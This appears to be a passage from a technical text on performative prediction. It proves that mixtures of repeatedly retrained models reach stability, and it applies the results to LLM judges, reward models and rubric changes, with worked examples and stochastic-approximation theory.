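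To prove this, fix an alternative model θ′. Let uₜ be the expected value of ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′) when z comes from D(θₜ), and let vₜ be the same difference on the one sample zₜ. The mixture's excess loss over θ′ is the average of the uₜ, which splits into two terms:

(1/T) Σ uₜ = (1/T) Σ (uₜ − vₜ) + (1/T) Σ vₜ.

The last term is at most Regret/T, because θ′ does no better on the observed data than the best model in hindsight. The other term averages to zero. The algorithm is deterministic, so the past determines θₜ before zₜ arrives. Since zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), the expected value of vₜ given the past is uₜ.

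The proof of Theorem 3.5 needs ε because it compares the data from two different models. Here each model is compared with θ′ on that model's own data, so it doesn't matter how D(θ) changes with θ.

The number of rounds depends on the loss. In this table, G is the largest gradient and R is the largest distance between two models.

| Loss | Algorithm | Regret/T is at most | Rounds for a gap of 0.01 if G = R = γ = 1 |
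|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent with steps proportional to 1/√t | 1.5GR/√T | 22,500 |
| Strongly convex | Retraining on all data so far, or gradient descent with steps 1/(γt) | G²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) | About 340 |

For a linear model, squared error and logistic loss on a single data point are convex but not strongly convex. The online Newton step reaches a gap of order d·log(T)/T for these losses, where d is the number of parameters.

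These bounds hold on average over the samples. A guarantee for a single run needs an extra term that depends on the number of models needed to cover the parameter set. Suppose there are 1,000 parameters, a grid of about 150 values for each is enough to cover the set, and losses lie between −1 and 1. The extra term then takes about 4 million rounds to fall to 0.1.

### The jumping example again

In the earlier squared-loss example, where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 as θ reaches ½, retraining on the latest data makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0. Each model has a loss of 1 on the data it induces, whereas a constant forecast of ½ would have a loss of ¼, so the gap is ¾ at every round.

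Retraining on all the data so far sets each model to the average of the past outcomes. From a start at 1, the models are

1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7, …

The stability gap of the mixture is 0.19 after 10 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000. All but 26 of the first 1,000 models lie within 0.01 of ½.

None of these models is stable alone. A model at ½ produces only 0s, and a model just below ½ produces only 1s. The mixture produces equal numbers of both, and ½ is the best forecast for an even split. In this example, the mixture also comes close to the performative optimum, but in some other problems the stable solutions have the highest loss.

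### Fewer deployments

Deploying a model and waiting for the data to respond is often the slowest step. Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce the number of deployments needed to reach a gap of δ to about d·log(1/δ), ignoring constants and smaller logarithmic factors, in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*.

Their algorithm keeps a region of candidate models. It deploys one from the middle, estimates the average gradient on the resulting data, and discards the side of the region that the gradient points toward. Once the region is tiny, the algorithm calculates how often the mixture should use each deployed model, without further deployments. Each deployment needs on the order of 1/δ² samples, or 1/δ if the loss is strongly convex.

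In the jumping example, this amounts to repeatedly halving an interval. A model at 0.5 produces a 0, which rules out the upper half. Models at 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375 all produce 1s, and each rules out the lower half of what remains. The tenth model is at 0.499. A mixture that uses 0.5 and 0.499 about half the time each has a gap of about 0.0005, compared with 0.19 after ten rounds of retraining on all the data.

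Farina and Perdomo prove that no method can do much better when δ is small compared with 1/d. The factor d makes the method impractical for a policy with billions of parameters. Gradient descent needs fewer deployments in that case because its bound doesn't contain d. For a reward model with 1,000 adjustable parameters and δ = 0.01, d·log(1/δ) is about 4,600.

Mixtures also connect to the older theory. The algorithm's mixtures meet a slightly stronger condition than stability. If the loss and the response meet the conditions of Theorem 3.5 and ρ is at most 1, the average of the mixture's parameters is a stable model. This holds even at ρ = 1, where retraining may not converge.

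### Which judges the mixture theorem covers

The theorem allows every kind of abrupt response described so far. Developers may rewrite the rubric as soon as the exact pass rate exceeds 80%. A judge may reverse its verdict when one companion output in its prompt changes. When the deployed model is the reward model, the policy may jump between two nearly tied answers.

The loss must be bounded, as scores between 0 and 1 are. The Bradley–Terry loss grows with the size of a mistake, so a reward model that scores the worse answer 10 points above the better one has a loss of about 10. This loss is bounded if the reward model's scores are bounded.

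Noise and systematic error in the judge are both part of D(θ), so neither breaks the theorem, though the mixture inherits the judge's bias.

Low regret is the hard requirement to meet. The expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities, and a linear loss is convex, so a policy that adjusts the probability of each output directly needs no penalty for curvature. However, gradients estimated from sampled outputs are bounded by some G only if every output keeps some minimum probability. A reward model with a linear head also qualifies, and the labels provide everything needed to compute its gradient.

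Large networks remain outside the theorem, because their losses are not convex in the weights and no proof gives them low regret. Farina and Perdomo show that one can't simply drop convexity. In judge terms, let θ between 0 and 1 be how heavily a policy uses headings, and suppose the judge rewards novelty by scoring any amount of headings by its squared distance from the amount in the policy's own outputs. Every policy then scores 0 on its own data. For any mixture of policies, however, switching to at least one of the two extremes, no headings or the maximum, would score at least ¼, so the gap never falls below ¼.

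Representing the policy by probabilities removes the problem. Suppose a policy writes no headings half the time and the maximum number the other half, and the judge measures novelty relative to the average, ½. Both choices score ¼, the highest possible score, so this policy is stable.

For a network, a developer can at least estimate the regret. After several rounds of reward-model training, the developer can train a single reward model on the preference data from all rounds and compare its average loss with that of the deployed reward models, each measured on the data its own deployment produced. The estimate may be too low, since training might not find the best single model.

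### What it takes to deploy a mixture

The theorem doesn't cover the last model, which is the one developers normally deploy. In the jumping example, the last model is always close to ½ but has a gap of about ¼.

To use the mixture, developers keep the earlier checkpoints and draw one at random. The judge must then respond to the checkpoint drawn. Suppose two checkpoints have pass rates of 79% and 81%, and developers rewrite the rubric when the pass rate exceeds 80%. If they draw a checkpoint for each scoring period, as the theorem describes, half of the periods lead to a rewrite. If they draw one for each output, the overall pass rate is exactly 80% and they never rewrite the rubric.

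A stable mixture can also come from a loop that never settles. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* extends the theorem to several learners whose data depend on all of their models. If each has low regret, then on average no learner could have done much better by using one fixed model throughout. This setting fits a policy and a judge that both learn. In the earlier example of a circle, x₁ is the policy's use of a trick and x₂ is the judge's penalty. The point (x₁, x₂) moves in a circle if the policy minimises x₁x₂ and the judge minimises −x₁x₂. Over a full circle at constant speed, x₁, x₂ and their product all average zero. Either learner's loss would also have averaged zero if it had used any fixed value instead, so the mixture of all points on the circle is exactly stable.

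### Judges with memory and judges that change

The same paper lets the data in round t come from any distribution Dₜ, which may depend on every model deployed so far and on outside events. The proof carries over because it only needs zₜ to be a fresh draw from Dₜ given the past. The conclusion becomes

average loss of θₜ on Dₜ ≤ lowest average loss of any fixed model on D₁, …, D_T + Regret/T,

on average over the samples. It holds for a judge whose rubric accumulates criteria and for a judge that the provider replaces halfway through.

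The inequality describes only the rounds that have already happened. With a fixed distribution map, deploying an old model again reproduces the data it was tested on, but with memory, a checkpoint from round 10 would face a different rubric in round 1,000, so the mixture of old models no longer has a guarantee when deployed again. The comparison also scores alternative policies under the rubrics that the actual policies produced, even though a policy that had avoided a trick from the start might have led to a different rubric.

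A policy can have almost no regret over a whole run and still fit the current judge poorly. Suppose a frozen judge prefers an amount of headings of 0.2 for 500 rounds, and its replacement prefers 0.8 for the next 500. The loss is the squared distance from the preferred amount. A policy that starts at 0.2 and retrains on all the data so far stays there until the swap, then moves up to 0.5 by the last round. Its average loss is 0.0901, compared with 0.09 for the best fixed policy, 0.5, so its average regret is almost zero. But its loss in the last round is 0.09 under the new judge, when a policy at 0.8 would have zero loss.

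Lee and Zrnic's stricter version of regret would register this loss, because it compares each round with that round's own stable point.

Developers could discard the old data each time they swap judges and restart the count of rounds. After k rounds with the new judge, the bound for strongly convex losses is G²(1 + ln k)/(2γk). With seven rounds between versions and the constants of the jumping example, where G²/(2γ) is 1, the bound is 0.42, which is large for a loss that never exceeds 1. A small gap under the current judge also does not limit the loss under the next one.

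### Filling in the jump

Stochastic approximation offers a guarantee about the latest model. Its classical form requires the average update h to be Lipschitz, which fails at a jump. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin (2005), in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions*, replace h(x) with a set of allowed updates F(x). The parameters then follow solutions of a differential inclusion,

dx/dt ∈ F(x),

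which means that the direction of movement at each moment must belong to the set.

F(x) contains only h(x) where h is continuous, and at a jump it contains the values on both sides and everything between them. *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) describes the general construction, named after Krasovskii, which takes all the values of h within a small distance of x, includes all their weighted averages, and lets the distance shrink to zero. *Remarks on Differential Inclusion limits of Stochastic Approximation* (2023) shows that, under suitable assumptions on the distributions, a narrower set due to Filippov is enough. It leaves out values that h takes only at isolated points, such as exactly on the threshold.

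In the jumping example, the gradient update is 2(y − θ). It tends to 1 as θ approaches ½ from below and equals −1 at ½, so F(½) is the whole interval from −1 to 1. This interval contains 0, so ½ is a resting point, and the model moves towards ½ from everywhere else. Retraining on all the data so far is an algorithm of this type, because each new outcome moves the model 1/t of the way towards that outcome. The theory therefore explains why the models approach ½, although none of them is stable.

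For the 80% rule, resting at the jump means that the two rubrics alternate in proportions that make their effects on the pass rate cancel. Suppose the rubric in force depends only on the current pass rate under the old criteria, and that each training step raises this pass rate by 1 percentage point under the old rubric and lowers it by 2 points under the new one. The pass rate then hovers around 80%, with the old rubric in force two thirds of the time.

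Benaïm and colleagues require the following:

- **The set.** F(x) must be non-empty, closed, bounded and convex at every x, and its largest element may grow at most linearly with x. If allowed updates at nearby points approach a limit, that limit must be allowed too.
- **The step sizes.** They must add up to infinity and shrink to zero. If the noise is bounded, as it is when scores and gradients are, any steps that shrink faster than 1/log n are small enough. Steps of 1/√n therefore qualify, although their squares add up to infinity.
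- **The noise and the parameters.** The classical conditions on the noise's mean and on bounded parameters still apply.

Under these conditions, the parameters approach an internally chain transitive set. From any point in such a set, one can reach any other by following solutions inside the set for long stretches, with arbitrarily small corrections between them. A single resting point or a closed cycle is such a set, but a single point that every solution leaves for good is not.

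So "convergence" here doesn't mean that training stops. Proving that it stops requires a Lyapunov function, as in the classical theory. In the jumping example, the distance to ½ serves as a Lyapunov function. If the jump is reversed, so that models below ½ produce 0s and the others produce 1s, then 0, ½ and 1 are all resting points. Solutions starting at ½ may stay there or leave in either direction, so the limit depends on the starting point and the noise. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (2026) applies the method to games among several types of player, and covers limits at discontinuities and cyclic limits.

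The theorem doesn't require a convex loss, so x can hold the weights of a network as long as they stay bounded. It can also hold a judge's memory if that memory is a fixed-length list of numbers, but not if it is a growing text rubric. The set-valued map F must stay the same throughout, so switching model versions starts a new problem with step sizes that have already shrunk. The theorem doesn't cover constant learning rates.
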